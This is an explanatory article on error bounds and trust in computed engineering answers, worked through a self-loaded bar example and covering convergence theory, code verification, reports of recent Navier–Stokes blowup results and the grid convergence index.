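# Certified Numerical Solutions in Safety-Critical Engineering: Error Bounds and Trust in Computed Answers

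## What a computed answer is and how it can be wrong

A certified numerical solution is an approximate answer to a set of equations that comes with a proved limit on its distance from the exact answer. Most computed answers in engineering come without such a limit, but engineers still use them for serious purposes. For example, a manufacturer may compute the stresses in a metal implant to judge whether it will fracture, a case from FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a seminar by the US Food and Drug Administration. Aircraft makers compute what happens when a bird hits a wing or an aeroplane comes down on water, two cases from EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a proposed memorandum from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

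The equations behind such questions rarely have a solution that can be written as a formula, so a computer solves a simpler, finite problem instead and prints a number. The number is usually close enough, but occasionally it is not. In 1991, the Sleipner A oil platform sank after a calculation understated the forces in its concrete walls. In the same year, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an incoming missile because rounding errors had accumulated in its clock.

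In *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003) ask how the people who write, run and rely on such calculations should assess their confidence in them. In practice, whoever signs the safety decision needs to know what must accompany a number before someone may rely on it. The same question applies to the numbers that neural networks now produce, which usually have no error bound.

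### A bar with a known answer

*Real-time Error Control for Surgical Simulation* (2016) points out that a computed answer is hard to judge mainly because the exact answer is generally not available for comparison. It helps to start with a case where the exact answer is known.

Take an upright rod held between two rigid blocks and loaded by its own weight. Let u(x) be the distance by which the point at depth x moves down, and choose units in which the rod's length, its stiffness and its weight per unit length all equal 1. The balance of forces then reads

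−u″ = 1 on (0,1), with u(0) = u(1) = 0.

The equation, the load, the supports and the material data make up the mathematical model. Its exact solution is u = x(1−x)/2, so the rod sags most in the middle, by 0.125. The stress, in these units, is the slope u′ = 1/2 − x. It is a pull of 0.5 at the top, falls to zero halfway down, and becomes a squeeze of 0.5 at the bottom. Suppose the safety decision depends on the peak stress, which engineers would then call the quantity of interest. Its exact value here is 0.5.

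If nobody could solve the equation exactly, the finite element method could still approximate the displacement. It divides the bar into n pieces, called elements, which meet at points called nodes. The elements and nodes together form the mesh. The simplest version of the method assumes that the displacement varies linearly within each element, which reduces the unknown function to a short list of numbers, the displacements of the nodes.

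With four equal elements there are three such unknowns, u₁, u₂ and u₃, because the two ends cannot move. Each interior node receives the weight of half an element on either side, 1/4 in all, and the forces at each node must balance:

- 2u₁ − u₂ = 1/16
- −u₁ + 2u₂ − u₃ = 1/16
- −u₂ + 2u₃ = 1/16

The solution is u₁ = u₃ = 3/32 and u₂ = 1/8. These are the exact displacements at the three nodes, which happens in simple one-dimensional problems like this one but not in general. The stress, however, is not exact. In the top element, it is the rise in displacement divided by the element's length, (3/32)/(1/4) = 0.375, which is 25% too low.

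The missing 0.125 is the weight of the topmost half-element. The method assigns this weight to the end node, where it passes straight into the block without stretching the bar. For n equal elements, the loss is 1/(2n) and the computed peak stress is 1/2 − 1/(2n).

Suppose the material may carry a stress of at most 0.45. The true peak of 0.5 exceeds that limit by about 11%, so the bar is unsafe. With four elements, the computed peak is 0.375, well under the limit. The bar still passes with eight elements (0.4375) and with ten (exactly 0.45), and fails only with eleven or more. An overestimate of the same size would have wasted some material, but this underestimate leads to the approval of an unsafe part, and the error can't be detected from the number 0.375 alone.

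### Four errors between the object and the number

The mesh is only one source of error in a computed answer. First, someone replaces the object with a mathematical model, and the difference between reality and the model's exact solution is the modelling error. Replacing the model's equations with a finite system then introduces the discretization error, or mesh error. A computer solves large or nonlinear systems by successive improvement, and stopping early leaves what Roy and Oberkampf, in *Simulation Verification and Validation*, call the iterative error. Finally, computers store numbers with finitely many digits, roughly seven in single precision and about twice that in double, which causes rounding error.

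The bar example can show all four kinds of error. Suppose the real bar is 4% heavier than the model assumes, so its true peak stress is 0.52. Suppose also that the solver starts from zero displacement and repeatedly recomputes each node's displacement from its neighbours' previous values. It stops after nine of these sweeps, and the analyst writes down three digits.

| Stage | Peak stress | Error that enters |
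|---|---|---|
| Real bar | 0.52 | |
| Model, solved exactly | 0.5 | modelling: −0.02 |
| Four elements, solved exactly | 0.375 | discretization: −0.125 |
| Nine sweeps of the solver | 0.359375 | iterative: −0.015625 |
| Three digits | 0.359 | rounding: −0.000375 |

The total error is the last value minus the first, 0.359 − 0.52 = −0.161, and it equals the sum of the four entries on the right. This holds for any computation, since each error is the difference between two neighbouring stages and the intermediate values drop out:

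total error = modelling error + discretization error + iterative error + rounding error.

The mesh causes the largest error here. Roy and Oberkampf describe this discretization error as usually the largest of the numerical errors and the hardest to estimate. *Balancing truncation and round-off errors in practical FEM* (2019), a study of one-dimensional problems much like the bar, describes how the error falls as a finer mesh adds unknowns, until accumulated rounding takes over and further refinement makes the answer worse. The best attainable accuracy is at the point where the error stops falling.

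A computed answer can also be wrong because of mistakes. EASA lists program bugs and wrong input files, and classes both as errors that no set procedure will find. If a program mistakenly halved the load on the bar, the peak stresses would still converge as the mesh became finer, but to the wrong value of 0.25.

The errors can cancel when they have opposite signs. Suppose the real rod is 25% lighter than the model assumes. Its true peak stress is then 0.375, exactly what the four-element computation gives. An engineer who refined the mesh to a hundred elements would get 0.495 and might well conclude that the coarse mesh was more accurate. But for a rod whose weight is as assumed, the coarse mesh still gives 0.375, while the true value is 0.5.

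The sum is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody can compute the modelling error directly. The true value in nature is known only through measurements, which have errors of their own, so Roy and Oberkampf give measurement error a separate term. *Dual Weighted Residual-driven adaptive mesh refinement to enhance biomechanical simulations* (2025) adds that modelling error is hard even to define, because no perfect model exists to measure it against. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) states that missing physics, wrong parameters and numerical error can be partly confounded, so data alone may not separate them. For the lighter rod, a single stress measurement could not have shown that there were two errors.

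### How large is the error?

For the four-element bar, the size of the error depends on which quantity is measured and where. The displacement error is zero at the nodes and reaches 1/128, or about 0.008, between them. The peak stress is off by 0.125.

To speak of the error of a whole solution, mathematicians use a norm: a rule that turns a function into a single non-negative number. The number is zero only if the function is zero everywhere, it doubles when the function doubles, and the norm of a sum never exceeds the sum of the norms. Finite element theory mostly works with the energy norm, so named because its square is proportional to the elastic energy that the error would store if it were a real deformation. With u_h for the computed displacement, the energy norm of the error on the bar is

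‖u − u_h‖ = ( ∫₀¹ (u′ − u_h′)² dx )^(1/2).

Since the bar has length 1, this is the root mean square of the stress error. Within each element, the stress error falls linearly from 1/(2n) to −1/(2n), so the norm is 1/(n√12), or 0.072 for four elements.

That is well below the error in the peak stress. Someone who knew the energy norm of the error exactly and added it to the computed peak as a safety margin would get 0.375 + 0.072 = 0.447, and the unsafe bar would pass again. A statement about the error in a norm has to be converted into one about the quantity of interest before it can support the decision.

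All of these figures depend on knowing the exact solution, but the residual can be calculated from the computed solution alone, so many methods of judging mesh error start from it. The residual is what remains when the approximate solution is put into the original equation, here 1 + u_h″. Inside each element u_h is a straight line, so u_h″ is zero and the residual is 1, which means the whole distributed load is left unbalanced there. The computed stress drops suddenly by 1/4 at each of the three interior nodes, and these drops act like point forces that balance the load. The residual is different from the error, because inside the elements it stays at 1 however fine the mesh, while the error shrinks as the mesh is refined.

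### Estimates and bounds

An error estimate is a computed guess at the size of the error, and it may be too small. A guaranteed error bound is a number proved to be at least as large as the error, under stated assumptions. The effectivity index is the estimate or bound divided by the true error, and it can be computed on test problems like the bar, where the true error is known.

Suppose an estimator puts the error in the bar's peak stress at 0.06. Its effectivity index is 0.06/0.125 = 0.48, the corrected peak is 0.435, and the bar passes against the limit of 0.45. Now suppose another method gives a guaranteed error bound of 0.15, with an index of 1.2. The true peak could then be as high as 0.525, which doesn't prove the bar unsafe but means it can't be declared safe at 0.45. A guaranteed bound has an index of at least 1, and to be useful its index should not be much larger. If the material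 could carry 0.6, a bound of 0.15 would show that the bar is safe, but a bound of 0.3 would be too large to show it.

Both kinds of statement can come before the computation, from theory (a priori), or after it, from the computed solution (a posteriori).

### Verification, validation and the two meanings of "certified"

Engineers split the checks along this chain into verification and validation. Verification means showing that the equations are solved correctly and accurately enough. Validation means showing by experiment that the equations describe reality well enough for the intended use. According to the FDA, verification concerns mathematics and software and needs no real-world observations, while validation requires them. In the rod example, comparing 0.375 with 0.5 is verification, and comparing either number with a reading from a strain gauge on the rod is validation.

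Verification has two parts, which EASA treats separately. Checking the program is done once for each version of the code, while checking the accuracy of the solution must be repeated for every analysis. NASA's standard for models and simulations (2024) defines verification more broadly, as compliance with the model's requirements and specifications.

The word "certified" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In numerical analysis, a certified solution is an approximate solution delivered with a guaranteed error bound. *Discretization error cancellation in electronic structure calculation* (2017), a paper on molecular simulation, uses "certification of the result" in this sense. In aviation, certification is an authority's formal finding that a product, such as an aeroplane, meets its safety rules. EASA says that it does not approve software tools and only checks the compliance data they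 generate.

Regulatory certification seldom requires a proven bound on numerical error. For the structure of large aeroplanes, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) allows analysis only for the kinds of structure for which "experience has shown this method to be reliable". According to *AC 25.307-1*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the basic intent of that rule has not changed since the early 1940s, before engineers had electronic computers for finite element analysis. The rule for large helicopters in eCFR's *Proof of structure*, part of the continuously updated online version of the code, applies the same test of experience. EASA's proposal does ask applicants to address mesh error by refining the mesh and checking whether the answer settles, but this gives an estimate of the error, not a bound. For medical devices, FDA recommends that applicants supply some information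 about numerical error, with the level of rigour decided case by case.

The authorities have reason to look beyond the mathematics, because a guaranteed bound on the numerical error limits only the distance between the computed answer and the exact solution of the equations. Suppose the bar's peak stress was computed as 0.5, with a proved error of at most 0.001, and the material could carry 0.51. According to the calculation, the bar would be safe. But if the real bar were 4% heavier than the model assumed, its peak stress would be 0.52, which is more than the material could carry.

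## What a convergence theorem promises

Mathematicians can prove some things about the difference between a computed answer and the exact solution of the equations before anyone runs a computation. A convergence theorem gives conditions under which the discretization error shrinks to zero as the mesh becomes finer, and often how fast. Such theorems are the reason to trust a method at all, but they rarely give the size of the error on a particular mesh.

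### Consistency, stability and convergence

The simplest case is the finite difference method, which replaces derivatives with differences between values at neighbouring points. With points a distance h apart, the bar's equation becomes

(−uᵢ₋₁ + 2uᵢ − uᵢ₊₁)/h² = 1.

For h = 1/4, these are the same three equations as in the finite element calculation.

Substituting the exact solution into the difference equations usually leaves a remainder, called the truncation error. A method is consistent if this error tends to zero with the mesh width h, so that the difference equations approach the right differential equation. It is stable if there is a constant K, the same for every mesh, such that changing the load by at most d changes the computed solution by at most Kd. It is convergent if the computed values approach the exact ones as h tends to zero.

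The Lax equivalence theorem connects the three. It applies to linear problems that are well-posed, meaning that a solution exists, is unique and varies continuously with the data. For these, a consistent method converges if it is stable, and an unstable one cannot converge for all data. Tekriwal, Duraisamy and Jeannin (2021), in *A formal proof of the Lax equivalence theorem for finite difference schemes*, give a short proof that consistency and stability are enough. The error at the points satisfies the difference equations with the truncation error as its load, so stability gives

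error ≤ K × truncation error.

They verified the argument in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every logical step, and then applied the theorem to u″ = 1 with fixed ends, which is the bar's equation up to sign.

For the bar, K = 1/8, because a load of 1 everywhere moves the middle by 1/8 and no load of at most 1 moves any point further. The truncation error is at most h²/12 times the largest fourth derivative of u. For the uniform bar that derivative is zero, which is why the node displacements came out exact.

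A bar whose weight per unit length grows with depth as 12x² is a better test. Its exact displacement is x − x⁴, the truncation error is 2h², and the theorem bounds the error by h²/4. With h = 1/2, the computed displacement at the midpoint is 0.375 instead of 0.4375, an error of 1/16. With h = 1/4, it is about 0.4219, an error of 1/64. Both errors equal the bound, and halving h divides the error by four. An error that shrinks like hᵖ has order p, so this one has order 2.

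### A consistent scheme that fails

Suppose the temperature u of a rod follows the heat equation ∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x², with both ends held at zero. The explicit scheme computes each new temperature directly from the old ones:

new uᵢ = uᵢ + r(uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁), where r = Δt/h²

and Δt is the time step. The scheme is consistent for any fixed r. Take eight intervals, so that there are seven interior points, and start with a temperature of 1 in the middle and 0 elsewhere.

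| Step | r = 1/2 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, −1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0.25, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.25, 0 | 0, 1, −2, 3, −2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.125, 0, 0.375, 0, 0.375, 0, 0.125 | 1, −3, 6, −7, 6, −3, 1 |

With r = 1/2, each new value is the average of its two neighbours, so the temperature can never exceed its old maximum. With r = 1, the computed temperatures of a rod that can only cool reach 6 and −7 after three steps. The cause is a sawtooth pattern, whose signs alternate from point to point. Each step multiplies this pattern by about 1 − 4r, which is −3 when r = 1. The factor's magnitude stays at or below 1 only if r is at most 1/2. With r = 1, a sawtooth rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ would grow to about 1 in roughly 35 steps.

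Refining the mesh can cause the failure. A time step of 1/128 is just stable with h = 1/8, but if an engineer halves h and keeps the time step, r rises to 2 and the sawtooth grows about sevenfold per step. To stay stable, the engineer has to divide the time step by four whenever h is halved. This kind of failure is easy to notice, unlike the plausible 0.375 from the four-element bar.

### Céa's lemma

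Finite element theory usually takes another route. Multiply the bar's equation by any displacement v that is zero at both ends, and integrate by parts:

∫₀¹ u′v′ dx = ∫₀¹ v dx.

Mathematicians shorten this to a(u, v) = ℓ(v). The exact solution satisfies it for every such v. The finite element solution u_h satisfies it only for the functions v_h that the mesh can represent, here those that are linear within each element. Bueler (2026), in *Why the FE method works*, sets the two problems side by side. Subtracting one from the other gives

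a(u − u_h, v_h) = 0 for every v_h.

In terms of energy, the error is perpendicular to everything on the mesh. Pythagoras' theorem then applies:

‖u − v_h‖² = ‖u − u_h‖² + ‖u_h − v_h‖².

No function on the mesh is therefore closer to the exact solution, in the energy norm, than the computed one.

Céa's lemma, which the French mathematician Jean Céa proved in his doctoral thesis of 1964, extends this to problems without the bar's symmetry. It needs two constants, with a(v, v) ≥ α‖v‖² and |a(v, w)| ≤ M‖v‖‖w‖. Then

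α‖u − u_h‖² ≤ a(u − u_h, u − u_h) = a(u − u_h, u − v_h) ≤ M‖u − u_h‖‖u − v_h‖,

where the equality in the middle uses the perpendicular error. Dividing by α‖u − u_h‖ shows that the finite element error is at most M/α times the smallest error possible on that mesh.

What remains is to ask how well the mesh can fit u, and one candidate is the function that matches u at the nodes. With linear elements, its error in the energy norm is at most h/π times the root mean square of u″. With polynomials of degree p in each element, and a smooth enough solution, the general result is

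‖u − u_h‖ ≤ C hᵖ,

where C depends on the shape of the elements and on derivatives of u.

For the bar, u″ is −1 everywhere, so the estimate gives h/π, or 0.0796 with four elements and 0.0398 with eight. The true errors, h/√12, are 0.0722 and 0.0361. The effectivity index is therefore 1.10, which is very good for a bound calculated without a computed solution.

| Elements | Energy norm of error | Error in peak stress | Largest displacement error |
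|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0722 | 0.1250 | 0.0078 |
| 8 | 0.0361 | 0.0625 | 0.0020 |
| 16 | 0.0180 | 0.0313 | 0.0005 |

The stress errors halve with each refinement (order 1), while the displacement error falls by a factor of four (order 2). Saying that a method "has order 2" therefore means little without specifying the quantity.

### One mesh and an unknown constant

We can calculate C for the bar because its equation gives u″ directly. In most two- and three-dimensional problems, C depends on derivatives of the unknown exact solution. Without C, the order of convergence describes how the error changes with h once h is small enough, but it doesn't limit the error on the current mesh. Comparing results from several meshes can show whether the error is following the predicted rate, but the theorem doesn't specify how fine the mesh must be for this to happen.

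A small change to the rod shows how misleading this can be. Let its weight per unit length be 1 + sin(8πx), so that heavy and light stretches alternate but the total weight stays the same. The true peak stress rises from 0.5 to 0.54. With four or eight equal elements, the heavy stretch on one side of each node offsets the light stretch on the other, and the computed peaks are 0.375 and 0.4375, the same as for the uniform rod. An engineer who saw those two numbers might reasonably expect them to settle at 0.5 and approve a material that can carry 0.52. The convergence theorem holds for this rod too, but the uneven weight affects the computed peak only on finer meshes.

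### Corners

The estimate also assumes that u has enough derivatives. u lacks them at a re-entrant corner (one that points into the material), such as the inner corner of an L-shaped section.

Consider a shaft with an L-shaped cross-section under twist. The stress is the slope of a function that behaves like r^(2/3) at a distance r from the inner corner, so the stress itself grows like r^(−1/3), without limit. Elements of size h cannot follow this growth within a distance of about h. The squared error from that region is roughly proportional to

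∫₀ʰ (r^(−1/3))² r dr = (3/4) h^(4/3),

and the energy norm of the error is therefore proportional to h^(2/3). The order drops from 1 to 2/3, and on a uniform mesh higher-degree polynomials don't raise it. Halving the error takes eight times as many elements instead of four. At a crack tip the order is 1/2, and it takes sixteen times as many. Engineers can restore the full order by making the elements progressively smaller towards the corner.

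The peak stress is a worse problem than the energy norm because it is infinite in the mathematical model. Each halving of h raises the computed value by about 26%, so a safety decision can't rest on that value converging under refinement. A real corner has a small radius and a finite peak stress, but the usual order of convergence appears only when the model includes that radius and the elements are smaller than it.

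### Where the theorems run out

Corners only slow convergence down. Other problems violate the assumptions more seriously.

The Lax equivalence theorem covers linear equations, but the equations of fast gas flow are nonlinear and can produce shocks, thin fronts across which pressure and density jump. The derivatives used to estimate the truncation error don't exist at a jump. The Lax–Wendroff theorem applies to schemes that conserve mass, momentum and energy. If such a scheme converges, its limit satisfies the conservation laws in integral form. But the theorem doesn't prove that the scheme converges, and several solutions may satisfy the laws in this form, only one of which is physical.

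Most industrial calculations of turbulent flow solve equations for an averaged flow, with an empirical model for the effect of the eddies. There is no general proof that these equations have a unique solution. In large-eddy simulation, which computes the large eddies and models the small ones, the model often depends on the element size. Refining the mesh then changes the equations, so the results have no fixed exact solution to approach.

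When two parts press together, the area of contact is one of the unknowns. Convergence theorems cover frictionless elastic contact, but the order of convergence is limited because the solution is not smooth at the edge of the contact area. With strong friction, the equations may have more than one solution.

A computation can even converge to the wrong answer, as some models of fracture do. Suppose a bar's material weakens once it stretches beyond some point. In a simple model, all further stretching occurs in a single element, and the energy needed to break the bar is proportional to that element's volume. As h tends to zero, so does this energy, and the computation converges to a bar that breaks without absorbing any energy. Engineers avoid this by including a length in the material law, which changes the mathematical model, not the numerical method.

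### A smooth flow that becomes singular

Calculations of water flow, or of air at low speed, start from the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations, which are Newton's second law for a viscous fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = νΔu + f, ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an external force. The usual error estimates assume that the exact solution stays smooth throughout the computed time. In two dimensions, smooth data guarantee this. Whether they also do so in three dimensions was an open question until September 2026, when an internal AI system at OpenAI proved that smooth data do not guarantee a smooth solution.

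The main theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* concerns a fluid that starts at rest. For every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, confined to a bounded region and a limited time, that makes the fluid's speed grow without bound by time 1 while its kinetic energy stays bounded. This settles two of the four alternative statements in the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem. According to OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof assistant Lean has checked a version of the proof.

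The construction starts with the flow and derives the force from it. Any incompressible flow satisfies the equations if the force is defined as its residual, so the hard part is finding a flow that blows up while its residual stays smooth. OpenAI uses a vortex that spirals inward and becomes more and more slender. If τ is the time left before blowup, the vortex's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its speed grows slightly faster than τ^(−1/2). Its volume shrinks so quickly that the energy of the core tends to zero. Small oscillating pulses around the core carry the momentum that would otherwise require an infinite force.

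A simulation of this flow might give no clear sign of the singularity. Elements of size h cannot resolve the core once its radius falls below h, which happens at a time roughly h² before the singularity forms. Any single mesh could still give finite speeds, and the singularity would probably appear only as a peak speed that keeps rising as the mesh is refined, like the stress at the corner.

The proof rules out a general theorem guaranteeing smoothness for all smooth three-dimensional data. An analyst who relies on an error estimate must now assume or establish smoothness for the particular flow. Without smoothness, it may also be unclear which exact solution the error refers to. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that generalized solutions still exist, but OpenAI cites a construction by Albritton, Brué and Colombo in which different generalized solutions share the same initial state and the same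 force, which is singular at the initial time.

Keeping the force small does not always prevent blowup either. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) shows that every smooth flow has a force close to its own that causes blowup, if closeness is measured weakly enough. The method shrinks OpenAI's solution. A copy 100 times narrower needs a force a million times stronger for a ten-thousandth of the time, but one measure of the force's total size (its root-mean-square strength over space, added up over time) falls to a tenth. Under stricter measures that also count rapid variation in space, a small enough force cannot make a fluid at rest blow up. But if the fluid is already moving, the force that causes blowup can be arbitrarily weak at every point and moment, according to *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei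 and Ren, 2026).

None of this makes such a flow likely in a pipe or around a wing. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) proves that a solution with the main features of OpenAI's stays regular if the force is zero or analytic (equal to a convergent power series near each point). Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that many experts find OpenAI's approach unnatural, and describes the force it needs as very contrived and unlike anything in the real world. But blowup can also occur without a force. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the unforced case by another route in November 2026.

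A real fluid cannot reach infinite speed. Well before that point, compressibility and eventually the motion of individual molecules would matter, and the difference between the fluid and the equations would be a modelling error. Justin Beroz, who runs an engineering company specialising in turbulence, told Kovac in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that the effect on engineering is "not much". Beroz was more concerned about the accuracy of ordinary flow simulations. A new aeroplane can take a decade and $30 billion to develop, and Beroz said roughly half of that time and money goes into physical prototypes and wind-tunnel tests because the software isn't good enough.

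## Testing the program and estimating the mesh error

A convergence theorem describes a method in the abstract. An engineer runs a program, which may contain mistakes, on a particular mesh, and usually doesn't know the constant C for that mesh. The engineer therefore needs to check whether the program carries out the method and estimate the mesh error in the answer.

### Manufactured solutions

A tester can check a program against problems with known answers, but such problems are scarce and mostly simple. For very fast, chemically reacting gas flow, *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (2020) notes that the available exact solutions cover only a small part of what a program has to compute. In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester instead picks the answer first and then derives the load that would produce it.

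For the bar and the finite difference method, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a smooth function that is zero at both ends, such as u = sin(πx). It doesn't have to be physically plausible.
2. Put it into the equation. Since −u″ = π² sin(πx), this is the load that makes the chosen function the exact solution.
3. Give the program that load and run it on a series of meshes, each twice as fine as the one before.
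4. Subtract the chosen solution from each result. If E(h) is the error with mesh width h, the observed order is log₂(E(2h)/E(h)). Compare it with the theoretical order, which is 2 here.

The table gives the error at the middle of the bar for a correct program and for one that mistakenly applies 99% of the load.

| Intervals | Correct program | Load 1% too small |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0530 | 0.0425 |
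| 8 | 0.0130 | 0.0028 |
| 16 | 0.0032 | −0.0068 |
| 32 | 0.0008 | −0.0092 |

The correct program's observed orders are 2.03, 2.01 and 2.00. With eight intervals, the faulty program is more accurate than the correct one because the missing load partly cancels the mesh error, so a test on that mesh alone would not reveal the fault. On finer meshes, the faulty program's error settles near −0.01 instead of shrinking, and its observed order no longer matches the theory. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016), which applies the procedure to a toolkit for plasma simulation, relies on order tests for this reason and describes them as the most rigorous check of an implementation.

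The procedure is good at finding wrong coefficients, wrong signs, missing terms and boundary formulas whose order is too low. It works whether a person or a language model wrote the program. How well it works depends on the chosen solution. If the tester had picked x(1−x)/2, the finite difference program would have returned it exactly on every mesh, so the tester could not have measured the order of convergence. The paper on hypersonic flow therefore recommends smooth functions whose derivatives are generally not zero, but smooth functions barely test the parts of a flow program that handle shocks.

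A correct program can show an order of accuracy that differs from the theory. *OpenSBLI* (2016), which describes a system that writes flow solvers automatically, tested schemes of even orders from 2 to 12. Only the twelfth-order results showed an anomaly, probably because the errors had become as small as the rounding error. In *Numerical scheme for solving the nonuniformly forced cubic and quintic Swift-Hohenberg equations* (2020), a second-order program for a model of pattern formation showed order 2 with one manufactured solution and about 4 with another, because part of the error happened to cancel. The second solution alone would have given little evidence about whether the program was right.

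The test won't find a bug in an option that it leaves switched off, or one that makes the program slow without changing its answer. It will reveal a bug that halves every load, but if an engineer types half the load into the input file for the real bar, the program will still pass the test and the answer for the bar will be wrong.

### Nine programs and one set of data

Hatton (1997), in *The T-Experiments*, measured how common mistakes are in scientific programs that people already use and trust. In the first of two experiments, he used automatic tools to check about 3.3 million lines of Fortran and 1.9 million lines of C from dozens of organisations, in fields that included nuclear engineering and aerospace. The checks covered misuse of the language that is likely to cause a failure eventually, such as using a variable before giving it a value. He found about 12 serious faults per 1,000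 executable lines of Fortran and somewhat fewer in C. The rate had no visible relation to the field or to how critical the software was.

A fault of this kind may never affect a result, so the second experiment compared results. Oil companies process seismic recordings with long chains of mathematical operations, and commercial secrecy had led them to write their programs independently. Hatton and a colleague, Andy Roberts, ran the same recordings through nine of these packages, each around 750,000 lines long. The main sequence consisted of 14 published algorithms, and a 46-page document fixed every setting that a user could choose. Hatton and Roberts compared the outputs after each step.

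After the first step, which only reads the tape and reformats the numbers, the packages agreed to within 0.001%, about the limit of single precision. By the fourth comparison they differed by around 8%. At the end, where a geologist would start to interpret the data, the spread was around 100%. Agreement had fallen from six significant figures to one, and Hatton estimated that differences this large could put a $20 million well in the wrong place.

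Rounding can't explain this, because a single package gave the same results to four figures on different machines and compilers. Some outputs were shifted by one or two samples, a typical sign of miscounting positions in an array, and Hatton corrected for these shifts before calculating the differences. The package furthest from the rest also varied, so the problem wasn't one bad product. The most direct evidence of software faults came from reporting conspicuous discrepancies to the developers. They found a fault in every case, and fixing it removed the discrepancy. According to the abstract of the fuller 1994 account, reproduced in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021), disagreement grew by about 1% per 4,000 lines of code.

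The data are more than thirty years old and come from one industry, whose raw recordings contain at least as much noise as signal. Nobody knew the right answer, so the experiment could measure only how much the nine packages disagreed, and an error shared by all nine would not have shown up.

In a later comparison of flow programs, Diskin, Thomas, Rumsey and colleagues (2015) got more encouraging results. They ran two NASA programs and one from the German aerospace centre DLR on an aerofoil and a flat plate, with the same turbulence model in each. As the meshes became finer, the results appeared to approach the same limit, though in different ways. This shows that independent programs can agree when their users fix the equations exactly and refine the mesh far enough. It doesn't contradict Hatton's result, because the comparison covered only three widely used programs and two simple two-dimensional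 shapes.

### A program with a proof

Testing can't show that no mistakes remain. *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (Boldo et al., 2011) goes further and proves that one short C program is correct. The program computes the motion of a vibrating string with a second-order finite difference scheme.

They first annotated the code to state what each part must achieve. The tool Frama-C turned these annotations into theorems. Automatic provers proved many of the simpler ones, and the researchers proved the rest in Coq, the proof assistant that Tekriwal and colleagues used for the Lax equivalence theorem. The theorems establish that the program never reads outside its arrays, that it follows the scheme, that the scheme converges, and that the accumulated rounding error stays below a stated limit. Bounding the rounding error was delicate because each error affects all the later time steps. The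 proof tracks how each error spreads and shows that the total grows no faster than the square of the number of steps.

*Trusting Computations* (2012) presents every step from the differential equation to the numbers the program produces. The result is much stronger than any test could give, but it covers a one-dimensional equation and a program far shorter than the 750,000 lines of a seismic package. The bound on the scheme's own error also contains constants that depend on the exact solution, so even with a perfect program, the user has to find out how large the mesh error is.

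### Richardson extrapolation

The usual way to estimate it is to solve the problem on several meshes and see how the answer changes. Lewis Fry Richardson introduced the idea in 1910. Let f(h) be the quantity of interest computed with elements of size h, and assume that the error follows a single power of h:

f(h) = f₀ + C hᵖ.

Here f₀ is the exact value, and f₀, C and p are all unknown. Three meshes give three equations. Let the element sizes be h, rh and r²h, and call the results f₁ (finest), f₂ and f₃ (coarsest). Subtracting removes f₀:

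- f₂ − f₁ = C hᵖ (rᵖ − 1)
- f₃ − f₂ = C hᵖ rᵖ (rᵖ − 1)

Dividing the second line by the first leaves rᵖ, which gives the observed order,

p = ln[(f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)] / ln r.

The first line then gives the error on the finest mesh, C hᵖ, and subtracting that from f₁ gives the extrapolated value:

f₀ = f₁ + (f₁ − f₂)/(rᵖ − 1).

For the bar with two, four and eight elements, the computed peak stresses are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375. The differences between successive results are 0.125 and 0.0625, so rᵖ = 2 and p = 1, as the theory predicts. The extrapolated value is 0.4375 + 0.0625 = 0.5, which is exact because the bar's error is proportional to a single power of h. In most problems the error has further terms, so the extrapolated value is only an approximation.

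### The grid convergence index

Engineers rarely report the extrapolated value as their answer. More often they use the size of the correction to put an error band around the finest result. The American engineer Patrick Roache proposed the grid convergence index (GCI) for this purpose:

GCI = F × |(f₁ − f₂)/f₁| / (rᵖ − 1),

where F is a safety factor. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, recommends F = 3 with two meshes and F = 1.25 with three or more. The value of 3 has a simple origin. When an engineer halves the element size with a second-order method, rᵖ − 1 is also 3, and the GCI equals the plain relative difference between the two results. Roache wanted to express every refinement study on that familiar scale. The division by rᵖ − 1 matters because an engineer could otherwise make the difference look small just by refining very little.

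For the bar, the GCI is 1.25 × 0.0625/0.4375, or 17.9%. The true error is 14.3% of the finest value. The stress band runs from 0.359 to 0.516 and contains the exact value, 0.5. It also extends above the 0.45 the material can carry, so an engineer who looked at the band would not approve the bar from the eight-element result.

The earlier rod with alternating heavy and light stretches has the same computed peaks as the uniform bar on these three meshes, so the observed order is again exactly 1 and the band again ends at 0.516. But the rod's true peak is 0.54. If the material could carry 0.52, an engineer who followed the whole procedure would find perfect agreement with the theory and approve an unsafe rod. The GCI estimates the error but doesn't put an upper limit on it. A guaranteed bound requires information about the load between the nodes, which the three peak stresses don't contain.

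A fourth mesh, with sixteen elements, would have revealed the problem. The computed peak on that mesh is 0.494, and the observed order calculated from the three finest meshes drops from 1 to 0.14.

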